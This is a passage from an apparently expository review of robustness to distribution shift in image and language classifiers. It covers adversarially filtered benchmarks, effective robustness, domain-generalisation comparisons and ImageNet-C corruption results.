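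In the formula, a positive cosine raises accuracy by the same mechanism that lets an opponent lower it. In the worked example, a cosine of 0.2 adds 0.1 on the probit scale and raises accuracy after the shift from 87.5 to 89.5 percent. Even this modest gain requires information about $\Delta$, because random directions almost never align so well. Their typical cosine is 0.003.

Miller and colleagues simulated this by adding 50 or 100 training examples from a third source, whose class averages lay closer to the shifted ones. The added examples raised accuracy after the shift but lowered it on the original source, because weights that suit the new direction fit the original classes less well.

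None of this makes the shift adversarial, because the people who collected the test images would have collected the same ones whatever the model had seen in training. The criterion is weaker than the condition in the theorem, since it requires only that the shift not depend on the model. The model may still depend on the shift, so even without an adversary, a classifier can do better than the line predicts because its developers gathered the right data.

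### Tests built from a model's mistakes

ImageNet-A fails the criterion for at least one model, because Hendrycks and colleagues kept only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. They ran two versions of the model on ten crops of each photograph and discarded the photograph if either version labelled any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15 percent confidence. Typical classifiers score 90 percent or more on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. The graduate students who built the set scored about 90 percent on ImageNet-A itself.

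The filter picked up more than the quirks of particular trained networks, because classifiers of that generation shared weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, and it classified only 2.2 percent of the photographs correctly. DenseNet-121, which has a different design, also scored about 2 percent.

The Gaussian model can represent this too. Suppose an opponent aims the shift at one classifier, and a second classifier's weights have a cosine of $\rho$ with the first one's. The second classifier then loses a further $0.5\rho$ on the probit scale. If both had 95 percent accuracy before the shift, the targeted one falls to about 74 percent, one with $\rho=0.5$ falls to about 82 percent, and one with $\rho=0$ falls to 87.5 percent, the same as without an opponent. A test aimed at one model therefore also lowers the accuracy of similar models, though by less.

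Changing the training images did little for ResNet-50 on this test. Hendrycks and colleagues tried several augmentation methods, which alter or mix training images to add variety, and the best reached 7.3 percent. Training against adversarial examples lowered the score to 1.7 percent. Training first on a collection about ten times the size of ImageNet raised it to 11.4 percent. Newer designs helped more. Res2Net-50, a network of similar size, scored 14.6 percent, and its larger version scored 22.4 percent. DeiT-base, a design from late 2020 that uses no convolutions, scored 28.2 percent.

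Taori and colleagues plotted models' accuracy on ImageNet-A, a filtered test, against their accuracy on ImageNet and found a sharp bend at ResNet-50. Less accurate models scored close to the 0.5 percent expected from guessing. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. By comparison, Recht and colleagues found a gain of about 1.1 points on ImageNetV2 for each point on the original test. Ordinary progress therefore closed the gap on ImageNet-A much faster, although that test started out much harder.

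Rapid progress on ImageNet-A is what one would expect against an adversary that acts only once. The images were filtered after ResNet-50 and its contemporaries had been designed, but designers of later models could respond to the filter, and nobody filtered again. ImageNet-A is therefore poor evidence for the argument from natural shift, because its early difficulty came partly from selection against a model and because later models quickly overcame that difficulty.

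### The filter and the model it catches

A language test called SWAG had a similar history. Each question gives the caption of a video clip and four possible next sentences, one of which is the real next caption. A language model wrote the three wrong endings, and simple classifiers picked out those that looked machine-written so that harder ones could replace them. When SWAG came out in 2018, the best model scored 59 percent. Taori and colleagues recount that the language model BERT scored 86 percent two months later, about the level of a human expert.

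Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, examined how BERT had done so well on SWAG. When they removed the caption and showed the model only the four endings, BERT still scored 74.8 percent. When they also shuffled the words in each ending, it scored 60.4 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. BERT had mostly learned to tell human writing from the output of a weak text generator. SWAG's filter had removed the clues that its own simple classifiers could find, but left those that only a stronger model could find.

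Zellers and colleagues then built a harder test, HellaSwag, using a better text generator and the large version of BERT as the filter. In 2019 that version of BERT scored 47.3 percent on it, while people scored 95.6 percent. Every other model they tried did worse than BERT, including one whose score fell from 59 percent on SWAG to 33 percent on HellaSwag. As with ImageNet-A, a test designed to be hard for one model was also hard for related models.

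They also varied the filter on part of the data. The large BERT scored 63 percent when a smaller BERT did the filtering, and filtering with the simple classifiers behind SWAG barely lowered its accuracy. The weaker the filter was relative to the tested model, the less it lowered accuracy. So a dataset's dependence on the filtering model is a matter of degree, and it fades as new models become less like that model. It may not disappear, though, since 63 percent was still far below human accuracy.

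### Scores that pick the worst case

In some tests nobody selects images in advance, but the scoring rule determines afterwards which ones count. Taori and colleagues used two sets of video clips in which neighbouring frames look almost the same to a person. A model gets credit for a clip only if it correctly labels every frame in a window of about twenty, so in effect its score depends on its worst frame. The frames are natural and the same for every model, but the worst frame differs from model to model.

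By the criterion, this is a weak form of attack, because the scoring rule selects from only about twenty frames, far fewer than the altered versions an attacker could try. Even this limited selection can lower measured accuracy. If a model were right on 95 percent of frames and its errors were independent, it would get all of 21 frames right only 34 percent of the time. In practice, errors on near-identical frames tend to coincide, so the drop should be smaller.

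One result suggests that the two video tests, which score models on a worst case, do resemble an attack. Models trained against adversarial examples did 6.7 and 4.9 percentage points better on these tests, on average, than their accuracy on single frames predicted, though most still scored below ordinary models because they were less accurate to begin with. On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, where nobody picks a worst case, Recht and colleagues found that a model trained this way did almost exactly as well as its ordinary accuracy predicted.

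A satellite-image test in the WILDS collection has a milder version of the same rule. Models train on pictures from 2002 to 2013 and are scored by their accuracy on pictures from 2016 to 2018 in the region of the world where they do worst. The rule is milder because there are only a handful of regions, all fixed in advance. Miller and colleagues found that the relation between accuracy on old and new pictures looked much the same whether they used worst-region or average accuracy. The rule also has a good reason unrelated to attacks, since people in every region need the system to work.

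### Benchmark makers as a slow adversary

A critic could still object that the field as a whole acts as an adversary. Researchers build test sets, publish the ones on which current models fail, and lose interest once models succeed. After each improvement, they publish a new test that the improved models fail, as attackers respond to a new defence with a new attack, though the cycle takes years instead of weeks.

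Zellers and colleagues propose that benchmarks should evolve together with the best models "in an adversarial way". Once models solve HellaSwag, they write, researchers should collect another dataset in the same format and see where models fail. LAION-C, a later set of image distortions, likewise exists because web-trained models had become too familiar with the old ones. If "robustness" always means success on the newest test, the problem can look unsolved however much models improve.

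The effect of such selection depends on what the benchmark makers can choose. Suppose they collect 1,000 shifts in random directions and keep the one that lowers a certain classifier's accuracy most. With the numbers from the worked example, this shift lowers the 95 percent classifier's accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points more than a typical random shift does, while an opponent who designs the direction lowers it by 13 points. Real collections of photographs probably differ along far fewer than 100,000 independent directions. But even with 100 dimensions, keeping the worst of 1,000 shifts would lower the classifier's accuracy by only three to four points.

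Benchmark makers can do more by choosing shifts that are hard for every model. If some shifts pull the classes much closer together than others, keeping the tests that models fail means keeping those with a low $\alpha$. They can even do this without looking at any model, by studying the training set and collecting what it lacks, as with the paintings and toys in ImageNet-R. This selection does not target a particular model's weak spot, but it probably makes natural shifts look more severe in published test sets than they usually are.

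The objection applies much less to ImageNetV2, because no model's mistakes influenced the choice of photographs. Recht and colleagues describe the new test set as independent of existing classifiers by construction, and say that accuracy dropped without an adversary. Finding no drop would also have answered their question about overfitting.

The ImageNetV2 team took its headline results from the hardest of its three test sets because that set best matched the original's selection frequencies. The team noted that its pool would have allowed a still harder set of correctly labelled images, but did not make that its benchmark. The statistical bias in the matching does not make the shift adversarial either. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that the drop from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 is really less than 3.6 percentage points. If so, the new photographs were harder than the team intended,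 but because of a mistake that had nothing to do with any classifier.

Researchers may well have kept using ImageNetV2 because models lose accuracy on it, so there is still some selection in which tests get attention. That selection cannot have changed the photographs, which have been public since 2019. Anyone who has designed a robustness method since then could look at the test first and try as many ideas on it as they liked. This gave designers the advantage of moving last, which attackers have over defences against adversarial examples.

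## Accuracy on the line and the record of robustness methods

The argument from natural shift also depends on evidence that the problem persisted despite researchers' serious efforts to solve it. Most of this evidence comes from experiments that ran hundreds or thousands of models through the same tests. Interpreting the results requires a measure that separates robustness from accuracy.

### Measuring robustness

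Suppose a new training method raises a classifier's accuracy on ImageNetV2. The classifier may have become more robust, or it may simply have become better at recognising objects, in which case its accuracy on the original images will have risen too. Taori and colleagues show with two invented models why accuracy on the shifted test set does not settle the matter:

| | Original test set | Shifted test set | Loss |
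|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Model B | 90% | 76% | 14 points |

Model B is slightly better on the shifted images, but it was ten points ahead on the unshifted ones, so Taori and colleagues would call model A more robust.

The size of the loss is not a reliable measure either, because it changes with accuracy. On ImageNetV2, more accurate models lost slightly less. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model with what is normal for its accuracy. They plot the two accuracies of many models with standard training and fit a straight line, after rescaling both axes in much the same way as the probit scale does. The line gives a baseline $\beta(x)$, the accuracy on the shifted test set that one would expect from a standard model with accuracy $x$ on the original. If $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ are a model's accuracies on the original and shifted test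 sets, its effective robustness is

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

For a rough illustration, one can draw a line on the probit scale through the results of just two models, AlexNet (56.5 percent on the original images and 44.0 percent on ImageNetV2) and the best model of 2019 (82.9 and 72.2). The line predicts an ImageNetV2 accuracy of 68.7 percent for a model with 80 percent accuracy on the original images, and 81.6 percent for a model with 90. If the shifted images in the example came from ImageNetV2, model A would have an effective robustness of +6.3 points and model B −5.6.

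Effective robustness can mislead when used alone. Suppose somebody had made model A by applying a robustness method to model B. Effective robustness would have risen by almost 12 points, but the new model would be less accurate on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which compares the treated model $f'$ with the model $f$ it came from:

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

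In this case $\tau$ is −1 point. A robustness method is useful only if both numbers are positive.

Miller and colleagues point out that a classifier can rise above the line by guessing. If the best model of 2019 answered at random on a quarter of all images, its accuracy would drop to 62.2 percent on the original test set and 54.2 percent on ImageNetV2. The rough line predicts 49.5 percent on ImageNetV2 for a standard model with that original accuracy, so the guessing model would have an effective robustness of +4.7 points but a relative robustness of −18 points.

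### 204 models on the same tests

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 trained ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, which included natural shifts, corruptions and adversarial examples. Of these models, 78 had standard training and supplied the baseline. Another 86 used a robustness method, such as training on adversarial examples, special data augmentation or a modified architecture. Thirty had trained on much more data than ImageNet contains. (These counts add up to 194, ten short of the total.)

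For four of the natural shifts, the test images came from a different collection process, and nobody picked out a worst case. Two of these tests use single frames from video clips. The table shows how well a straight line fits the standard models on each of the four tests. An $r^2$ of 1 means every model lies exactly on the line, and 0 means in-distribution accuracy does not help predict accuracy on the shifted images.

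| Shifted test set | $r^2$ of the line |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.00 |
| ObjectNet | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.95 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.83 |

Taori and colleagues think the fit on YTBB-Robust is looser because its categories match ImageNet's poorly, and perhaps because the video tests are small.

Almost none of the models with a robustness method rose above the line by a useful amount. A few did on YTBB-Robust, where the baseline is least certain. New architectures made models more accurate on both standard and shifted images but did not lift them much above the line. The main exceptions were some of the models trained on far more data, and the best of these reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

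The two video tests that score a model on its worst frame show why relative robustness matters. Models trained on adversarial examples had positive effective robustness on both. But the ResNet-50 models trained this way were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on the worst frames than an ordinary ResNet-50, so the ordinary model would have been the better choice for classifying video.

These results support the claim that the problem resisted effort, but they say less about how much effort went into natural shift itself. Many of the 86 models used methods that their designers had developed against altered images, where several of them do work. It is informative that this robustness rarely carried over to new photographs, but a method built for natural shift might have done better. The collection also had two gaps, which Taori and colleagues acknowledge. It had no models from distributionally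 robust optimisation, which trains for the worst case among data sources close to the training data. It also had no algorithms from domain generalisation, a field devoted to preparing models for sources they have never seen. (On ImageNet-R, which changes the style of the images, a few of the tested methods did rise well above the line.)

### The line beyond ImageNet

Miller and colleagues looked for the same pattern in other tasks, using more than 3,000 models. For each task, they trained many models on data from one source, varying the design, settings, random seed and amount of data. They then tested every model on new examples from that source and on examples from another source, and plotted the two accuracies on the probit scale. The models ranged from older methods, such as nearest neighbours and random forests, to recent neural networks.

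| Trained on | Tested on | What changes | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | Repeat of the collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Images taken from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Repeat of the collection | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW-WILDS | Later satellite images | Year, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, after ImageNet pretraining | New camera locations | Angle, lighting, background | 66 | 0.881 |
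| iWildCam-WILDS, from scratch | New camera locations | Angle, lighting, background | 63 | 0.536 |

The first four lines are very precise. The fit for wildlife photographs is weaker, particularly for models trained from scratch, where the line accounts for only about half of the variation. Some shifts, such as those between tissue slides from different hospitals, show no clear line.

Miller and colleagues then examined which choices move a model along the line. On CIFAR-10.2 they varied model size, the penalties that discourage overfitting and the optimisation algorithm. They also tested networks after every pass through the training data and trained models on random subsets of 1 to 80 percent of the images. In all of these experiments the models stayed on the original line, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. A network that has barely started training therefore has about the same accuracy on the new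 images as a finished network that learned from too few examples, if their in-distribution accuracies are equal. The same held for four other shifts, including the one in satellite images.

On ImageNet, Taori and colleagues found the same for training-set size. They trained models on as little as one thirty-second of the images and, in another experiment, on 500, 250 or 125 of the 1,000 classes. Accuracy changed, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not. So collecting more images from the same source raises accuracy on both test sets, but it does not shrink the gap between them by more than the line predicts.

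The pattern was regular enough for Miller and colleagues to conjecture that, for shifts such as the one from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a single formula predicts the out-of-distribution accuracy of every model with standard training to within one percentage point:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{D'}\approx\Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D)+b\big)$$

The slope $a$ and the offset $b$ depend on the shift but not on the model. Their Gaussian model gives this formula with $a=\alpha/\gamma$ and $b=0$.

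Miller and colleagues rely on earlier experiments to show that robustness methods fail, because a precise line through standard models does not rule out a method that produces models above it. Those experiments tested adversarial training, data augmentation, filtering layers and distributionally robust optimisation, and found no improvement over the standard trend on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet or satellite images. In 2021, the only clear way Miller and colleagues knew to leave the line on such shifts, without using data from elsewhere, was to mix in random guesses.

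Accuracy on new images rose whenever in-distribution accuracy rose, so even researchers with no interest in robustness were raising both. The people who designed robustness methods wanted to raise accuracy on new images above the line, but on these tests they mostly could not.

### Why distance bounds do not predict the line

Long before these experiments, theorists had derived limits on how much a shift can change a classifier's accuracy. In the simplest form, the change is no larger than a distance $d$ between the two data sources:

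$$|\mathrm{acc}_D(f)-\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)|\le d(D,D')$$

One suitable distance is total variation, the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two sources. The bound follows because "the classifier labels this example correctly" is an event.

On ImageNetV2 some models lost about 14 points, so the total variation distance must be at least 0.14. Even if the distance is exactly 0.14, the bound guarantees only that a model with 80 percent accuracy on the original images will score between 66 and 94 percent on the new ones, so accuracy could fall or rise. The rough line from earlier predicts 68.7 percent, and real models lie close to their trend.

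The comparison is sharper in the Gaussian model, where the distance can be calculated. With the values from the earlier worked example and a $\mu$ of length 2.33, total variation is about 0.33, so the bound allows a classifier with 95 percent accuracy to fall to 62 percent. By Theorem 1, its accuracy after the shift is within about a tenth of a percentage point of 87.5 percent, with 95 percent probability.

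The bound is so loose because it must hold for every possible classifier, including one whose errors fall exactly where the two sources differ. It therefore covers even a shift that an opponent has aimed at the classifier, because the distance between $D$ and $D'$ does not depend on what caused the shift.

Theorists have derived tighter bounds using distances between distributions that count only differences the classifiers under study could detect. Miller and colleagues object that even these bounds can precisely predict out-of-distribution accuracy only when it nearly equals in-distribution accuracy. In their experiments, out-of-distribution accuracy was much lower than in-distribution accuracy but still highly predictable.

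The idea behind the bounds still influenced the design of robustness methods. If a large distance between sources permits a large loss, it seems sensible to train a network to represent images from different sources similarly. Several domain generalisation algorithms do this.

### Algorithms built for unseen sources

In domain generalisation, a model trains on labelled data from several sources, called domains, and is then tested on a domain it has not seen. The benchmark PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and a model may train on three of these styles and be tested on the fourth. An algorithm can compare the training domains and look for patterns that hold in all of them, whereas standard training pools all the examples and ignores which domain each came from.

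These algorithms are the best evidence that researchers made a serious effort against natural shift, because their designers targeted unseen domains from the start. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) reviewed a hundred articles from a decade of this work. The literature is smaller than the one on adversarial examples, but it reflects a sustained effort by many groups.

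The articles were hard to compare because their experiments used different networks, datasets and rules for choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common testbed called DomainBed and ran standard training and thirteen specialised algorithms on seven image benchmarks. Two consist of rotated or coloured handwritten digits, and the domains in the other five differ in less controlled ways. For every test domain, they tried 20 randomly drawn combinations of settings for each algorithm. They ran the whole study three times and trained 58,000 models in total.

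Choosing among the 20 draws is itself difficult, because a developer has no labelled examples from the unseen domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways of choosing. The table gives accuracy on unseen domains, averaged over the seven benchmarks. CORAL, the most successful specialised algorithm, makes the averages and correlations of a network's internal features similar across domains.

| Images used to choose the settings | Standard training | CORAL | Worst algorithm |
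|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 66.6% | 67.5% | 63.3% |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.2% | 65.0% | 60.6% |
| Images from the test domain | 68.7% | 69.2% | 66.9% |

The last row is not a fair test because it uses information a developer would not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no algorithm beat standard training by more than one point, although their own results show CORAL 1.8 points ahead in the second row. They report that none of the improvements was statistically significant, but with three repetitions a test can easily miss a small real difference. CORAL came first under all three rules, so it may well have a slight advantage. That advantage is small for a decade's work, and several of the other algorithms did worse than standard training.

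Switching from an 18-layer to a 50-layer version of the same network raised the accuracy of standard training by 3.7 points, more than any specialised algorithm did. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that among models pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy on unseen domains depends mainly on accuracy on ImageNet. One would expect this if these models also followed a line.

The network size also helps to explain why earlier papers had reported more progress. Some of them used the smaller network, and some did not say how they had chosen their settings and may have used the test data to do so. With the larger network and careful tuning, standard training averaged 81.9 percent on four common benchmarks, slightly above the 81.6 percent average for the best published competitor on each. Promising results for defences against adversarial examples also disappeared under better tests, although natural distribution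 shift involves no attacker.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also ask whether the task is possible. It is unclear why a network trained only on realistic images should be able to recognise cartoons, and anybody who needed a cartoon classifier could label some cartoons. If the training domains in these benchmarks contain too little information about the new domain, every algorithm will fail, which would explain why the problem has resisted effort.

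### A partial disagreement

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, reached a more favourable verdict. They compared 19 methods and trained more than 85,000 models. They also separated three ways in which training data can differ from test data:

- Two properties go together in training but not in the test, as when most of the hearts are red.
- Some values of a property are rare in training.
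- Some values never occur in training at all.

Wiles and colleagues found that researchers had made progress over standard training. Pretraining and data augmentation brought large gains in many cases, and domain generalisation algorithms helped on certain datasets and shifts. But the best method varied across datasets and shifts, and they found no easy way to tell in advance which one to use.

Wiles and colleagues disagree with Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz partly about what counts as a method. In DomainBed, every model for the five benchmarks without digits, including those with standard training, started from ImageNet pretraining and used data augmentation. Wiles and colleagues test pretraining and augmentation as methods, so an improvement they credit to either is already part of the DomainBed baseline. They also use different datasets, four of the six showing simple shapes, toys or similar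 objects under controlled conditions, where it is easier to know which property has changed.

The remaining findings are compatible. If different algorithms help on different datasets, each will show little gain on average over seven benchmarks. The inconsistent gains that Wiles and colleagues found may be valuable to a developer who knows what kind of shift to expect. They are less useful against an unknown shift, because the developer would have to pick the right method without seeing the new data.

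### Comparisons since 2025

Standard training has remained hard to beat on DomainBed. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls its success "a persistent puzzle". It also quotes the developers of ERM++, a more carefully tuned version of standard training, who claimed the same year that ERM++ outperforms the earlier versions and all recent specialised methods on DomainBed.

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Dong and colleagues trained 7,402 networks to compare standard training with eight specialised methods on three tasks: recognising actions, diagnosing faults in motors, and judging whether a speaker's opinion is positive or negative. They used the same data splits and the same rule for choosing settings for every method,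 and concluded that recent methods improve only marginally on standard training.

Their figures are more favorable to the methods than that. The table includes one of the methods, MOOSA, which trains the network on additional tasks such as predicting one kind of input from another. The last column shows results for a model trained directly on the new domain, as an estimate of what is achievable.

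| Task and new domain | Standard training | MOOSA | Trained on the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, another kitchen | 63.0% | 67.5% | 74.5% |
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoon figures, whichever is new | 67.9% | 70.2% | 91.7% |
| Motor faults, other operating conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative opinion, another dataset | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

The rows for actions use video, sound and a record of movement between frames. Dong and colleagues also tested pairs of these inputs, which makes ten comparisons when models train on several domains. MOOSA had a higher average than standard training in all ten, by between 1 and 8 points. Two other methods, CMRF and JAT, also beat standard training in all ten. Such consistency is unlikely to be due to chance. Other methods were erratic. MBCD had the highest average for kitchen actions from video and sound,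 but came last on motor faults, below standard training.

These scores measure accuracy only on the new domain. They show positive relative robustness, but without the matching in-distribution accuracies we cannot tell whether the methods lifted models above a line or moved them along it. In either case, a developer who used MOOSA would have got a better model, so the conclusion from DomainBed does not hold for every kind of data. Even on motor faults, where the improvement was largest, MOOSA closed only a little over a quarter of the gap between standard training and a model that had seen the new operating conditions.

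## Corruption benchmarks, where targeted methods worked

Corruptions such as noise, blur and fog also involve no adversary, yet by 2020 researchers had made large gains against them, with methods that did little to improve performance on new photographs. Something other than the presence of an adversary must explain this difference in progress.

### How ImageNet-C scores a classifier

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose ImageNet-C's fifteen corruptions to imitate common causes of bad pictures. Gaussian noise changes every pixel by a random amount, as can happen in low light. Motion blur imitates a moving camera, and frost imitates ice on the lens. Where they could, they also varied each corruption from image to image, so that each foggy picture, for example, has a different fog pattern.

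Some corruptions hide objects more than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each classifier's errors by AlexNet's. If $E_{s,c}(f)$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c(f)=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}(f)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}(\text{AlexNet})}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the fifteen corruptions, as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

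In 2019 ResNet-50 scored 76.7. On unaltered images it made only 55 percent as many errors as AlexNet (an error rate of 23.9 percent against 43.5), so corruption removed much of its advantage. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the additional errors that corruption caused, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet. At that point corruptions looked much like natural shift, because better classifiers did better on the altered images but still lost about as much accuracy to the alterations as earlier ones had.

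Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage researchers from training on the fifteen test corruptions, because a network could learn those and still fail on a sixteenth. They allow training on other distortions. Taori and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with altered colour saturation, and it lost only 1 percentage point of accuracy when the saturation of the test images changed, compared with 12 for an ordinary model. But in their experiments, training on one corruption rarely helped against others.

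### Distorting the training images

The most successful methods train a classifier on a wide variety of distorted images. AugMix applies random combinations of simple operations, such as shifting the image or reducing its number of colours. DeepAugment sends each training image through a second neural network that normally reproduces or enlarges pictures. It randomly damages this network, for example by setting some weights to zero or reversing their signs, so that the output still shows the same object but in a distorted form. Neither method uses any of ImageNet-C's corruptions.

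Hendrycks and colleagues, who introduced DeepAugment together with ImageNet-R, reported these results in 2020. All three columns measure errors, so lower is better.

| Network and training | Error on ImageNet | mCE on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 23.9% | 76.7 | 63.9% |
| with speckle noise | 24.2% | 68.3 | 62.1% |
| with style transfer | 25.4% | 69.3 | 58.5% |
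| with AugMix | 22.5% | 65.3 | 58.9% |
| with DeepAugment | 23.3% | 60.4 | 57.8% |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 53.6 | 53.2% |
| with adversarial training | 46.2% | 94.0 | 68.6% |
| ResNet-152, standard | 21.7% | 69.3 | 58.7% |

DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered the mCE by 23 points and hardly changed the error on unaltered images. Switching to the much larger ResNet-152 lowered it by only 7. The two methods even beat a great deal of extra data. A still larger network, ResNeXt-101, reached 51.7 after pretraining on about a billion Instagram pictures, and 44.5 with the two augmentation methods and no extra pictures. (Web-trained models have since become familiar with these distortions.)

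The variety of distortions used in training seems to matter. Training with speckle noise, which is not among the fifteen test corruptions, cut the corruption error for Gaussian noise from 80 to 51. The error for motion blur fell only from 78 to 77, and the error for fog stayed at 66. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error on all fifteen corruptions.

Corruptions and adversarial examples both start from existing photographs, so one can compare how much accuracy the same network loses on unaltered images when it is made robust to each. In Taori and colleagues' collection, DeepAugment with AugMix raised ResNet-50's average accuracy on corrupted images from 41.6 to 58.3 percent and lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by 0.3 points. One version trained against adversarial examples raised average accuracy under four mild attacks from 21 to about 60 percent, but lost 14 points on unaltered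 images. Its accuracy on corrupted images also fell, to 32.4 percent.

Hendrycks and Dietterich give a more direct example of how an adversary makes robustness harder. Attackers had already bypassed a defence called Adversarial Logit Pairing, but it still made a classifier's predictions considerably more stable under small changes that weren't designed to fool it, such as slight noise or a gradual tilt.

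### Little of the gain reached new photographs

Taori and colleagues asked whether models that were more robust to synthetic changes also had higher effective robustness, meaning accuracy above the line, on natural shifts. They calculated the correlation between the two on each natural test, using every model without standard training. A correlation of 1 would mean that one predicts the other perfectly, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relation.

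| Natural test | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to small adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

A correlation of 0.24 means that robustness to corruptions accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For example, the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix gained almost 17 points on corrupted images but only 0.7 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which moved it from slightly below the line to almost exactly on it.

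On ImageNetV2, extra data helped more than augmentation. The ResNeXt-101 with both augmentation methods scored higher on corrupted images than the one pretrained on Instagram pictures (65.6 percent against 60.8), but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.3 points, compared with 1.6 for the Instagram model.

The correlations for video frames are higher, but they do not show that training on corruptions makes a model better at video. Other researchers had reported correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on video and accuracy under colour changes. Taori and colleagues suspect this was partly because more accurate models do better on both. Their ResNet-50 trained on altered saturation lost 18 percentage points on the worst frame of a clip, almost as much as the 19 points an ordinary model lost.

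### Where robustness did carry over

The clearest exception is ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, toys and other renditions, on which the ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points and the ResNet-50 had 10.2. The ResNet-50's gain came from higher accuracy on the renditions, which rose from 36.1 to 46.8 percent, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes stayed at 92 percent.

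One adversarially trained network had 22.7 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, the most of any model without extra data. Its relative robustness was 5.7 points, meaning it was that much more accurate on renditions than the network it was derived from. But if that original network was on the line, about 17 of the 22.7 points came from the new network's lower accuracy on photographs, which reduced the score the line predicts. Adversarial training doesn't reliably help with renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that scored 4.7 points lower on ImageNet-R than the standard one.

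On the worst frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust's clips, adversarially trained ResNet-50 models averaged 4.3 points of effective robustness but were still less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50. Results were better on single frames from YTBB-Robust, where a ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images had 5.4 points of effective and 6.3 points of relative robustness, and one trained on Gaussian noise had 3.6 and 4.0. Neither kind of training helped consistently on the other natural tests. Taori and colleagues leave the cause open. The clips come from YouTube, which compresses its videos, so one possibility is that the frames contain flaws similar to those in the training images.

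Hendrycks and colleagues tested for the same kind of transfer on 1,000 blurry photographs, which they found by searching Flickr for "blurry" and a class name. DeepAugment and AugMix lowered ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-C's artificial blurs by 20 points, from 65 to 45 percent. On the real photographs, they lowered it by 7 points, from 58.7 to 51.7 percent. The larger ResNet-152 had an error of 54.3 percent on these photographs with standard training.

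The results of Taori and colleagues are compatible with those of Hendrycks and colleagues, who conclude that ImageNet-C is a good proxy for real-world robustness and present this as a refutation of Taori and colleagues. Methods that work on artificial blur also help with real blur, though less, but blur does not account for the difference between ImageNetV2 and ImageNet. Taori and colleagues found that DeepAugment helps on ImageNet-R but provides no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

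### Why Gaussian noise leaves the line

For standard models, the linear relationship between clean and corrupted accuracy is also tighter under some corruptions than others. Miller and colleagues (2021) found an $R^2$ of 0.990 for CIFAR-10 models under fog, but only 0.44 under Gaussian noise, so two models with the same accuracy on clean images could differ widely on noisy ones.

Their Gaussian model suggests why. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so images vary a great deal in overall brightness and much less in fine detail. A covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the images of a class vary in each direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has an accuracy, on the probit scale, of

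$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D)=\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}}$$

Gaussian noise adds the same variance $s^2$ in every direction, which replaces $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma+s^2I$. This divides the classifier's position on the probit scale by

$$\sqrt{1+\frac{s^2\|\theta\|^2}{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}}$$

If images vary equally in all directions, this number is the same for every classifier, and their accuracies fall on a line. Otherwise the number depends on each classifier's weights, and the noise hurts accuracy most for classifiers that rely on directions in which clean images vary little.

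For example, one of Miller and colleagues' simulations used variances of 0.5 in most directions, 0.005 in a few, and 0.125 for the added noise. With these variances, a classifier that is 95 percent accurate on clean images would fall to 93 percent under the noise if it used only the high-variance directions, and to 63 percent if it used only the low-variance ones.

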